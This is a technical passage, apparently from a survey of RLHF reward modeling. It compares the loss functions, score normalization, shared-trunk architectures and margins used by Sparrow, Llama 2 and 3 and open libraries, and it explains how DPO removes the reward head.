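The distractor does not set the zero point of the reward scale, because the reward model scores it as a reply to the same conversation. Any offset for that conversation shifts all three scores equally and cancels when they are compared.

Sparrow's raters could also mark every reply in a comparison as bad. The loss then treats the rater as having picked an extra "phantom" reply with a fixed score of 0:

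loss = −log( 1 / (1 + Σ e^(r_i)) ) = log(1 + Σ e^(r_i))

The 1 is e^0, the term for the phantom reply, and the sum covers the real replies. The table compares this loss with the ordinary pairwise loss for two replies whose scores are always one point apart.

| Scores of the two replies | Pairwise loss if the first wins | Loss if the rater marks both as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.31 | 2.41 |
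| 0 and −1 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The pairwise loss is the same in every row because it depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. The phantom reply's score is fixed, so an offset added to the real replies' scores no longer cancels, and training pushes the scores of bad replies below zero.

This loss applies only when raters reject everything, and it can only lower scores. Glaese and colleagues therefore also penalized the squared sum of the scores in each group, the same centering penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used a year later. Because the sum includes the distractor's score, relevant replies tend to score above zero. If the distractor scores −4, the penalty is lowest when the other two scores average 2.

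InstructGPT had a single zero point of reward for all prompts, but Sparrow's zero point is meaningful in each conversation because it separates replies a rater would accept from those they would reject.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) later developed this idea by making "reject all" an option with a reward of 0 in a standard economic model of choice. Picking an answer then also shows that the labeler found it acceptable, so ordinary choices can raise scores as well as lower them. The standard for acceptability varies by prompt, since people tolerate small errors more readily in a story than in a factual answer.

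*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for reward models that predict both a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer's quality. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level of r or the common scale of r and s, but yes-or-no judgments against two fixed thresholds determine both. For example, if 84% of judgments place an answer above a threshold of 0 and 50% place it above a threshold of 1, then under a normal distribution r and s must both be 1. A single threshold would leave many combinations of r and s possible, but Sparrow needed only one threshold because its softmax already fixes the scale.

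### Adding preferences and rules

Sparrow's rule model scores a transcript by the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" as the answer to whether Sparrow followed a particular rule. It has no reward head. DeepMind trained it on conversations in which people tried to make the assistant break a rule. Since the rule is part of the input text, one model can check all 23 rules, and because the transcript comes before the rule, it only has to be processed once.

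Separate rule scores were useful because preference training alone made the model break rules more often. Adding the rule reward and adversarial conversations gave the lowest violation rate, and people still preferred the resulting model to the prompted baseline by a wide margin. The final Sparrow model broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations designed to make it do so.

The two rewards have different ranges. A rule score lies between 0 and 1, while a preference score has no limits. If preference scores had a standard deviation of 2 and average rule scores one of 0.05, a plain sum would depend almost entirely on preferences. Glaese and colleagues therefore normalized each reward before adding them:

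normalized reward = (reward − running mean) / running standard deviation

The running statistics track the scores the policy receives during training. After normalization, a reply one standard deviation above average gets the same reward on either measure. As the policy improves and violations become rare, the spread of the rule scores may shrink, and dividing by this smaller spread magnifies small differences.

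The order of normalizing and averaging also affects the balance between preferences and rules. Glaese and colleagues' main text describes normalizing the average rule score, but their formula normalizes each rule's score and then averages. If the 23 rules varied independently, that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, and preferences would count nearly five times as much. The difference would be smaller if violations of different rules tended to occur together.

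Sparrow also subtracted a small penalty for each token and a large one for badly formatted replies. Subtracting a penalty avoids the problem with OpenAI's fixed reward of −1 for unfinished summaries, because shifting the reward's zero point changes the rewards for valid and invalid replies equally.

For reranking, Glaese and colleagues combined the scores without running statistics:

σ(preference score − average preference score) × (product of the n rule scores)^(1/n)

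Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The geometric mean is lenient when there are many rules. If a reply has a 10% chance of following one rule and certainly follows the other 22, the second factor is still 0.90. If its preference score is one point above average, this reply gets 0.66 overall, while a reply with an average preference score that follows every rule gets 0.50.

Separate reward models were still in use in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs and a safety model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. Like Sparrow, DeepSeek-R1 used comparisons for general quality and absolute labels for violations.

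Normalizing each reward separately has also returned, for a partly different reason. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined GRPO with several rewards, which were usually added together before normalizing. Suppose a policy writes two answers, and a program can give each answer one point on each of two rewards. If the first answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one point or both. GDPO normalizes the two rewards separately within the group, which gives 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for both, and then normalizes the total over the batch. On competition mathematics, this raised accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO and kept more answers short.

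Sparrow normalized its rewards because their scales differed, and such differences also cause problems in GRPO. In *Two is better than one* (2026), adding two rewards before normalizing lowered accuracy because the reward with the larger scale dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten. Equal scales don't guarantee equal progress on both rewards. Liu and colleagues found that a policy may concentrate on the easier reward even when the harder one has more weight, and that giving the easier reward only after the answer meets a standard on the harder one helps. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps GDPO's separate normalization and directs each reward to the tokens it concerns.

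### One trunk for five models

Reinforcement learning for Sparrow required five large models: the policy, the reference model, the rule model and two preference models. One preference model was trained on all the comparisons and the other only on replies without evidence. Combining the two improved performance.

DeepMind froze the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers in every model and trained only the last 16. The models could therefore share one copy of the frozen "trunk" in memory, with separate top layers for each model. The value function shared the policy's layers and added a small network on top.

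Five separate 70B models would have about 350 billion parameters and take up 700 GB at 2 bytes each. Sharing the trunk reduces this to about 126 billion parameters (56 billion in the trunk plus 14 billion for each of the five models), or 252 GB. Only the policy's 14 billion trainable parameters and the small value network also need memory for gradients and optimizer states.

The saving in computation was probably smaller. Two models can share the trunk's output only when they receive the same text, and Sparrow's models received different versions of the conversation. The policy's input began with instructions, the preference models' input left out earlier searches, and the rule model's input ended with a question.

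OpenAI's small separate reward model and DeepMind's shared trunk save memory on different models. InstructGPT's 6B reward model added 3% to the parameters of its largest policy, while each of Sparrow's reward models added 20% but had the full depth of a 70B network. OpenAI's approach did not shrink the policy and reference model, which accounted for most of the memory in its largest run. Freezing 80% of the policy's weights and sharing them with the reference model would have reduced the memory for these two models from 3,150 GB to about 910 GB.

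Sharing a trunk between the policy and reward models makes them less flexible. OpenAI could use one reward model for policies of three sizes and retrain any network independently. Sparrow's reward models had to start from the same pretrained weights as the policy, and most of the policy's weights had to stay frozen. GopherCite was in between, with a small separate reward model and a policy that had 48 of its 80 layers frozen.

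### Freezing layers to steady training

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues froze layers to improve stability as well as save memory in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Their DeepMind system wrote statements that people with different political opinions might all accept. Each participant rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers trained a 70B reward model to predict these ratings from the participant's written opinion.

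Six ratings form 15 pairs. Bakker and colleagues dropped pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less. This strict filter made training faster and predictions better, even on test data that still included one-point differences. The final dataset had 10,434 pairs.

The reward model started from pretrained Chinchilla because the supervised model's input format was too different to help. Training updated only the last 25 layers, including the new linear head. For the first 0.1 epoch, or roughly a hundred updates, it updated only the head, so that the head could learn something about preferences before its random initial weights affected the layers below.

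The reward model began to overfit after 0.5 epochs in the first round of training and 0.8 in the second. Bakker and colleagues attribute this to the overlapping pairs, since each statement can appear in five of them. This is evidence from another lab for OpenAI's explanation of why its reward model overfit on shuffled pairs, although they did not report trying OpenAI's solution.

The undetermined offset also matters here because the system combines scores from different people. Suppose one person scores statements A and B at 2 and 0.5, and another scores them at 0 and 1. A has the higher average, but B has the higher minimum. If 10 is added to both of the second person's scores, A still has the higher average and now has the higher minimum too. Such a shift doesn't change the comparisons within each person's ratings, so those comparisons support choosing by the average but not by the least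 satisfied person. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores were comparable between people. They found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement between these ways of choosing, and arbitrary offsets are one possible reason.

### Shared trunks after Sparrow

In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt the shared trunk with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. Their Hydra-PPO keeps one base model with a language head and a reward head. One set of adapters turns this model into the policy, and another turns it into the value function. Switching the adapters off recovers the reference model and the reward model. The table compares Hydra-PPO with separate base models, also trained through adapters. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the memory and time figures are for the 7B model.

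| Design | Memory for weights | Seconds per sample | Win rate, 7B | Win rate, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate base models | 53.2 GB | 18.75 | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| One base, separate adapters for policy and value | 15.9 GB | 6.47 | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| One base, one set of adapters for both | 14.3 GB | 5.01 | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Sharing frozen weights did not hurt the larger model, but the smaller one did worse, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for both tasks. Sharing trainable weights made both models worse. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that the policy and value function should be separate, so letting them share trainable layers may have made Sparrow somewhat worse.

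Large training runs could also avoid the memory problem by spreading separate models over many processors, as *OpenRLHF* (2024) does for models with more than 70 billion parameters. According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), the policy and reward model normally have the same architecture and often start from the same checkpoint. They then train as separate copies, so later systems usually keep Sparrow's practice of starting from a common checkpoint but not its practice of sharing layers between the models.

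In some recent systems, the policy and the reward model share many more of their weights than they did in Sparrow. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single 7B model both to answer prompts and to judge answers in writing. It scored 44.8 on the AlpacaEval test of instruction following, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained against a separate judge, and it slightly outperformed that judge on RewardBench (85.2 against 83.6). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy also evaluates answers to tasks that are hard to verify, so it shares all its weights with the reward model.

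## Llama 2, Llama 3 and the open-source training libraries

In 2023, developers outside OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind began to rebuild the InstructGPT pipeline with open models. Nearly all kept its reward head and pairwise loss. They differed in how people ranked answers, how large the reward model was, which weights it started from and how they set the zero point of its scores.

### Volunteers' rankings in OpenAssistant

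OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to collect open training data for assistants. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message, much as InstructGPT's labelers had, but several people ranked each set.

The project merged their rankings with Tideman's method, a voting rule. For each pair of replies, it counts how many people prefer each one. It then accepts the results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle with those already accepted. Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies. Four choose A > B > C, three choose C > A > B and two choose B > C > A. A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method accepts the first two results and skips the third,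 so the merged ranking is A > B > C.

Merging discards information that the pairwise loss could use. C beats A in five of the nine separate rankings, so a reward model trained on them could learn that the two replies are about equally good. The merged ranking has only one comparison of A and C, which A wins. Score gaps learned from merged rankings therefore do not estimate the odds that a person prefers one reply to another.

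OpenAssistant also ranked replies that people had written, while InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers from language models. Reinforcement learning against the resulting reward model raised a 30-billion-parameter Llama model's Elo rating in chat from 979 to 1,068, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons with the earlier version. But it lowered the model's score on a coding test from 0.20 to 0.15.

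Kilcher and colleagues at OpenAssistant suspect that training their reward model on human-written replies partly explains why their gains were less consistent than InstructGPT's. During reinforcement learning, the reward model had to score a language model's text, which differed from the replies it had trained on. Anthropic's preference models had the opposite weakness. They had trained only on text from language models and badly misjudged an answer that researchers wrote. The OpenAssistant team planned to test its explanation by collecting rankings of its own models' answers.

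The project trained reward models of several sizes. According to *Report (draft)*, a working document on these experiments, the 1.4B and 6.9B reward models ranked the candidate assistants in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The 6.9B reward model tended to give higher scores to assistants with a higher validation loss. OpenAI saw the same with its SFT models, which kept improving after their validation loss began to rise.

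InstructGPT's use of all pairs from a ranking also passed into open code. A loss function that the GitHub user shahules786 posted in 2023 forms every pair within each group of replies. It adds a penalty on the squared scores:

β × ½ (r_w² + r_l²)

If the two scores are C + g/2 and C − g/2, this penalty equals β(C² + g²/4). Like the centering penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, it pulls the midpoint C toward zero, but it also narrows the gap g.

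### A 350-million-parameter reward model for a 66B policy

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft library that runs all three InstructGPT stages from one script. The library can average the policy's weights over the course of training and mix next-token training into PPO, two features that other replications often omitted. Its main examples use policies with 13 and 66 billion parameters and a reward model with 350 million. The larger policy is 189 times the size of its reward model, compared with 29 times for InstructGPT.

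Training the reward model took 15 minutes of a 13.6-hour run for the 13B policy. For the 66B policy, it took 5 minutes of a 9-hour run on more hardware. Using a small reward model reduces memory use more than training time. At 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one, the 13B policy and its reference model need 234 GB, and a 350M reward model and value function add about 6 GB. This fits in the 320 GB of memory on the eight-accelerator machine Yao and colleagues used. If the reward model and value function had 13 billion parameters each, the total would be 468 GB. DeepSpeed also reduces memory use in its own ways, so these totals only illustrate the difference.

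A larger reward model would slow training less than its size suggests, because it processes each finished answer only once. Yao and colleagues estimate that generating answers takes about 20% of the computation but can take a large part of the time, because the policy has to run once for each of 256 tokens.

The paper measures speed and cost, and its only evidence of quality is a sample conversation. It gives no reward model accuracy and does not compare the 350M reward model with a larger one. Given Gao and colleagues' results on overoptimization, the reward model's small absolute size is probably more of a danger than the ratio of 189.

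### Llama 2's paired comparisons and chat checkpoint

*Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), both from Meta, give the fullest public accounts of reward models for large open assistants. Meta changed several of InstructGPT's choices for Llama 2 and some of them again for Llama 3.

| | InstructGPT | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per judgment | Four to nine, ranked | Two, with strength of preference | Two, with strength of preference, and sometimes an edited third |
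| General reward models | One | Two, for helpfulness and safety | One |
| Starting weights | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets | Chat model | Pretrained model |
| Loss | Pairwise | Pairwise with a margin | Pairwise |
| Score normalization | Demonstrations average zero | Whitening during PPO | None reported |
| Main use | PPO | Choosing answers for fine-tuning, then PPO | Choosing answers for fine-tuning, before DPO |

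For Llama 2, Meta collected single comparisons because it wanted the widest possible variety of prompts. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. InstructGPT's rankings had instead favored more comparisons per prompt over prompt variety, with up to 36 overlapping pairs from one prompt. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and added 1.5 million from public datasets. As the models improved, annotators marked more pairs as nearly equal.

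Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 because helpfulness and safety can conflict. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The models did specialize, but Meta did not report results for a single model trained on all the data, so we can't tell from these figures whether two models were necessary.

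Both reward models started from chat model checkpoints. Meta wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the chat model, because a mismatch could lead it to favor hallucinations. A reward model that lacks a fact cannot distinguish a correct answer from a confident invention, and may score both on fluency. The argument is plausible, but Meta reported no test of it. The controlled experiments of 2025 also supported starting from chat checkpoints, though they measured benchmark accuracy, not hallucination.

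Meta also rejected InstructGPT's small reward model. It kept the pretrained model's architecture and trained reward models with up to 70 billion parameters, the size of its largest policy. For the 70B model it halved the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶, a smaller cut than Nakano and colleagues had made for their 175B reward model. Accuracy rose with model size and the amount of data, and had not leveled off by the end. Meta kept the one-epoch rule after finding that the model could overfit with longer training.

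*Llama 2* states that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better assistant. Later experiments by Ivison and colleagues suggest this claim is too strong, because a large gain in reward model accuracy changed their policy's average score by less than a point.

### A margin for strong preferences

Meta used the strength ratings by adding a margin m to the pairwise loss:

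loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

With a margin of 3, the chosen answer has to score 3 points higher than the rejected one for the loss to fall to 0.69, which is the ordinary loss for a pair with equal scores. If the gap is only 1, the gradient on each score has a magnitude of 0.88, compared with 0.27 without a margin, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly. Meta tried two sets of margins for the helpfulness model.

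| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

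The margin helped most on pairs with a clear winner, which Meta considered the most important for training the assistant, but the average gain was only about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch, so the test set had at most 14,000, and each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The comparison between versions is more precise than that because Meta tested them all on the same pairs.

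The margin also has a drawback: score gaps no longer match the odds of a preference. Suppose 90% of annotators would choose answer A over answer B, and all annotators would rate their choice significantly better. The table shows the score gap that gives the lowest average loss.

| Margin | Best score gap | Preference that this gap would ordinarily predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 96% |
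| 3 | 5.1 | 99.4% |

Meta saw a related effect in its own models, where margins pushed scores toward the extremes until they formed two clusters. The larger margin had a stronger effect. *Llama 2* recommends more work on calibration because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

### Combining and whitening Llama 2's two scores

For the first several versions of the assistant, Meta used the reward models only for rejection sampling. The 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward score. Only the order of the scores matters in rejection sampling. Meta later added PPO, which needed a single reward on a suitable scale.

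The logistic function first converted each reward model's raw score to a number between 0 and 1. If Meta had tagged the prompt as a safety risk, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold identified 55% of all unsafe answers.

Meta then converted the chosen score back to its raw value and whitened it to improve stability and balance it properly with the KL penalty. Whitening normally fixes both the mean and the spread of the scores, whereas InstructGPT had only shifted them. Meta set the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

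Whitening comes after the choice between the two scores, so it cannot correct a mismatch between their zero points. A safety score of 0.14 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.8. If ordinary answers to a prompt got a raw score of −3 from the helpfulness model, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would get a higher reward than a safe one.

Meta anchored the safety scores by adding a loss that trained the safety model to separate safe from unsafe answers, as DeepMind had done with its absolute judgments. With a raw score of zero as the dividing line, this raised the share of unsafe answers that the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. The helpfulness model had no such anchor, but its average scores rose with people's ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale, so large arbitrary offsets were probably uncommon.

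To watch for overoptimization, Meta also scored its assistants with a more general reward model that it had trained on public comparisons, and saw no divergence between that model's scores and those of its main reward models. This resembles Anthropic's test with separate train and test preference models, but it is weaker in one respect, because Meta's main reward models had also trained on public comparisons and could share the general model's errors.

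### What Llama 3 dropped and added

A year later Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew. Annotators still rated preferences on four levels, but Meta trained only on pairs they had marked "significantly better" or "better". A graded margin would then have had only two levels to distinguish, which may be another reason it helped less.

Meta also started the reward model from the pretrained checkpoint, but didn't explain why it had stopped using the chat checkpoint. The earlier argument about matching knowledge may have mattered less by then, since the policy and the reward model still had the same knowledge from pretraining. If the pattern in the 2025 experiments holds, Meta's large dataset would also have reduced the benefit of starting from a chat checkpoint.

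For some prompts, annotators improved the answer they had chosen, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback to revise it. This produced a ranking of three:

edited > chosen > rejected

The edited answers provide comparisons between two good answers, which Bai and colleagues had found too scarce in Anthropic's early data. A reward model might also learn to favor signs of editing instead of quality, because the edited version is always ranked higher.

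Llama 3's reward model training put the prompt and all its answers in one row of text, so K answers required processing prompt + K × answer tokens. InstructGPT also scored each answer once, but it processed the prompt again with every answer, for a total of K × (prompt + answer) tokens. Meta's examples averaged 1,042 tokens, with about 758 in the preceding conversation and 284 in the answer.

| Answers to one prompt | Tokens in separate rows | Tokens in one row | Saving |
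|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,084 | 1,326 | 36% |
| 3 | 3,126 | 1,610 | 48% |

Packing also keeps all comparisons from one prompt in the same update, as InstructGPT did by treating them as a single batch element. Meta's stated purpose was efficiency, however, and with at most three answers per prompt, there was little repetition to cause overfitting.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes packing several answers into a single row as an approximation to scoring them separately. A transformer reads from left to right, so the score of the second answer can depend on the first unless something blocks it. Meta shuffled the answers, which stops the reward model from learning that the best one always comes first or last. In Meta's tests, packing made training more efficient without lowering accuracy.

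Meta averaged the weights of reward models trained with different data or settings, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had kept the best of several reward models.

Meta used Llama 3's reward model mainly for rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 answers per prompt. Meta then trained the assistant with DPO, which it found took less compute than PPO at this scale and did better on instruction-following benchmarks.

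Meta also used the scores to filter training data, treating examples in the top quarter of reward scores as high quality. Unlike rejection sampling, this filter compares answers to different prompts, so each prompt's offset affects which examples pass. Meta had a Llama model rate the examples too, and the two methods often disagreed. It kept examples that either method rated highly, because this combination found the most good examples in an internal test. Arbitrary offsets could explain the disagreement, but the two methods may simply have measured different qualities.

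### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization pipeline

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization pipeline with open Pythia models to find out which details a reproduction needs to work. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ at every stage, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each one.

"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" kept OpenAI's zero point for rewards and its starting weights for the reward head and value function. It trained each reward model for one pass over 92,858 comparisons. It also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time the policy runs, which distorts both the KL penalty and PPO's limit on step size.

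Texts in a batch have different lengths, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding. Training then ignores every copy of that token, including the real one, so the policy may never learn to stop. This choice can also produce the wrong reward. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and reads the score one position earlier. If the two tokens were the same, that position would hold the last word or punctuation mark. In the example from their paper given earlier, the score would be 0.24, from the question mark, instead of 0.65.

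Accuracy rose with size, both on Reddit summaries and on news summaries, which the reward models had never trained on.

| Size of policy and reward model | Accuracy, Reddit | Accuracy, news | Agreement with GPT-3.5's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | About 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

On Reddit summaries, the gain averages 2.2 points per doubling of size, close to the 1.8 that Stiennon and colleagues measured. The policies also improved. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written references nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3B policy. PPO policies wrote longer summaries than SFT models, but they still won when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

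Two of the 1B runs overoptimized. They got more reward than the other runs but moved far from the SFT model, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One of these policies wrote strings of words with no spaces. The 1B reward model agreed poorly with GPT-3.5, which suggests that the reward model was the weak point, but the experiment scaled the policy and reward model together, so it can't separate their effects.

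Accuracy also varies with how strongly labelers preferred one response. The dataset records confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, and Huang and colleagues were surprised that the reward models did well at the bottom of the scale as well as the top. The 6.9B model's accuracy was 79.5% at 1, 58.9% at 4, 58.1% at 6 and 76.5% at 9. The scores 1 and 9 probably both mark strong preferences, for opposite summaries, while the middle scores mark near-ties. The accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness model likewise fell from 80.7% on the clearest pairs to 54.7% on the closest. An average accuracy in the sixties can therefore combine good performance on easy pairs with near-chance performance on hard ones.

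### Defaults in the training libraries

Most developers now encounter these choices as settings in a library such as Hugging Face's TRL, one of the best known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a typical TRL program, which loads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a text classifier with a single output, the reward head. The training data must have one column of chosen answers and one of rejected answers.

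That format, with one comparison per row, suits Llama 2's data better than InstructGPT's. A ranking of nine answers becomes 36 rows, and ordinary shuffling scatters them across the epoch, which OpenAI blamed for overfitting. To keep all of a prompt's comparisons in a single batch element, as InstructGPT did, users have to change how the library groups its data.

The libraries differ more in how they treat the zero point and scale of the scores. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.11.2, OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the documentation of the smaller library EasyDeL, and XTuner's Chinese-language guide *Reward Model 介绍* describe four approaches.

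| Library | Control over the scores | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, version 0.11.2 | Centering penalty | No |
| OpenRLHF, July 2026 | Score normalization | No, a command-line option turns it on |
| EasyDeL, June 2026 | Centering penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 | Yes |
| XTuner | InternLM2's loss, which keeps scores within a stable range | Part of its reward model training |

TRL's centering penalty was still off by default in September 2025, according to Hugging Face. By August 2026 Hugging Face recommended a coefficient of 0.01 for those who use it. EasyDeL's default is 0.1, although its example uses 0.01. If both scores in a pair are 5, the penalty at EasyDeL's default pulls each score down with a gradient of 2, twice the largest gradient the pairwise loss can produce. That leaves the network little freedom to score all of a prompt's answers above or below zero.

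None of these options exactly copies InstructGPT's shift of the constant b. OpenRLHF's reward head has no such constant, so any correction has to happen outside it.

XTuner also packs a chosen and a rejected answer into one sequence, but unlike Llama 3, it does so to avoid padding. Its attention code can process texts of different lengths without it. To reduce memory further, XTuner can train the reward head fully while updating the language model only through small added matrices.

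PPO is now one option among several. According to Hugging Face's documentation for TRL around version 0.13, the library's PPO code largely follows Ziegler and colleagues. OpenRLHF estimates that generating answers takes 80% of training time, so a larger reward model lengthens a run relatively little.

OpenRLHF also offers GRPO and other algorithms that have no value function, so OpenAI's concern that a 175B reward model would be a poor starting point for the value function doesn't apply to them. OpenRLHF can take rewards from a trained model, a remote server or a Python function that checks code or mathematics. A Python function has no weights to copy, so a developer who uses one with PPO has to start the value function from another model.

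### The usual setup in 2026

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the standard architecture as a pretrained language model with a scalar head, read at the last token. Lambert likewise says the score often comes from the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token. InstructGPT's basic design is therefore still in use, but instruction-tuned models have mostly replaced its starting weights, and plain pairs have mostly replaced its data format.

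The open reward models that people download fit this description fairly well. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five of them. The most downloaded, from the Skywork project, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and was trained on 80,000 pairs. Another started from the 70B version of the same model. ArmoRM is an exception because it predicts 19 separate ratings of an answer. InstructGPT's labelers also gave ratings of this kind, but its reward model did not use them.

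How reward models should account for strength of preference is still unsettled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the margin as a common extension, even though Meta had dropped it two years earlier. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) found that an intermediate margin works best, because a large one penalizes small differences in quality too heavily. It proposes setting the margin from the reward model's own confidence, so that people don't have to rate preference strength, and reports better accuracy and better results in downstream tasks.

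For the 70B model in the 2026 comparison, GPT-4o judged how much better each chosen answer was, and the developers weighted each pair's loss by that judgment instead of using it as a margin. In the earlier example, where 90% of annotators prefer answer A, a weight of 3 triples the pair's influence on the network, but the average loss is still lowest at a score gap of 2.2. A margin of 3 would move that gap to 5.1. Weighting therefore lets clear preferences count for more while the score gap can still be read as the odds of a preference.

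## Pipelines that train without a scalar reward head

InstructGPT's four decisions all concern a separate network trained to score an answer with a single number. Developers have since found three ways to do without that network. They can train the policy directly on comparisons, have a language model judge answers in words, or check answers with a program.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model with a few lines of algebra. They began with the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward of an answer y to a prompt x:

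r(x, y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), the sum over every possible answer, for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the pairwise loss, which leaves

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on this loss, which can be computed by running only the policy and the frozen reference model on both answers. The pipeline therefore needs no reward head, value function or PPO.

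Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The implied rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and the gap of 0.14 corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%. To reach 73%, the policy would have to multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and is weighted less as the predicted preference approaches 100%. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the policy's text could degenerate.

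DPO makes several of the 2022 design choices unnecessary. The implied reward model is the policy itself, so it always has the policy's size. DPO also fixes the reward's zero point. Among reward functions that differ only by an offset for each prompt, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, and DPO learns that one.

DPO removes the scalar reward head but keeps the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption. A developer with rankings still has to choose whether to train on pairs or on the whole order, since DPO also has a Plackett–Luce version. If the developer shuffles all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers, the policy trains on each answer eight times per epoch, as a reward model would. A single comparison can inflate one score in a reward model. In DPO it can do more direct damage by pushing the losing answer's probability toward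 zero in the assistant itself.

In DPO, choosing the starting weights means choosing the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the SFT model that generated the answers. If it isn't available, they first train a model to imitate the preferred answers, so that the reference is closer to the source of the data.

DPO would have saved little memory in InstructGPT's largest run, because the 6B reward model and value function took up only about 3% of the total. It saves much more when these two networks are as large as the policy and reference model. DPO also saves the time PPO spends generating answers, but the policy then gets no feedback on the new kinds of answers it learns to write.

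In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue. A pipeline can use DPO and still have a reward head. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO but used a scalar reward model to choose answers for fine-tuning.

### Reading a score from words

A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer. In the simplest version, the input ends with a question about the answer, such as whether its information is accurate, and the score is

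r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The score is 2.2 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, and 0 if the two are equally likely. Sparrow's rule model used the probability of "Yes" in a similar way.

This is closer to a reward head than it looks. The unembedding layer has a list of weights for every token, and subtracting one log-probability from another cancels everything except

r = (u_Yes − u_No)·h

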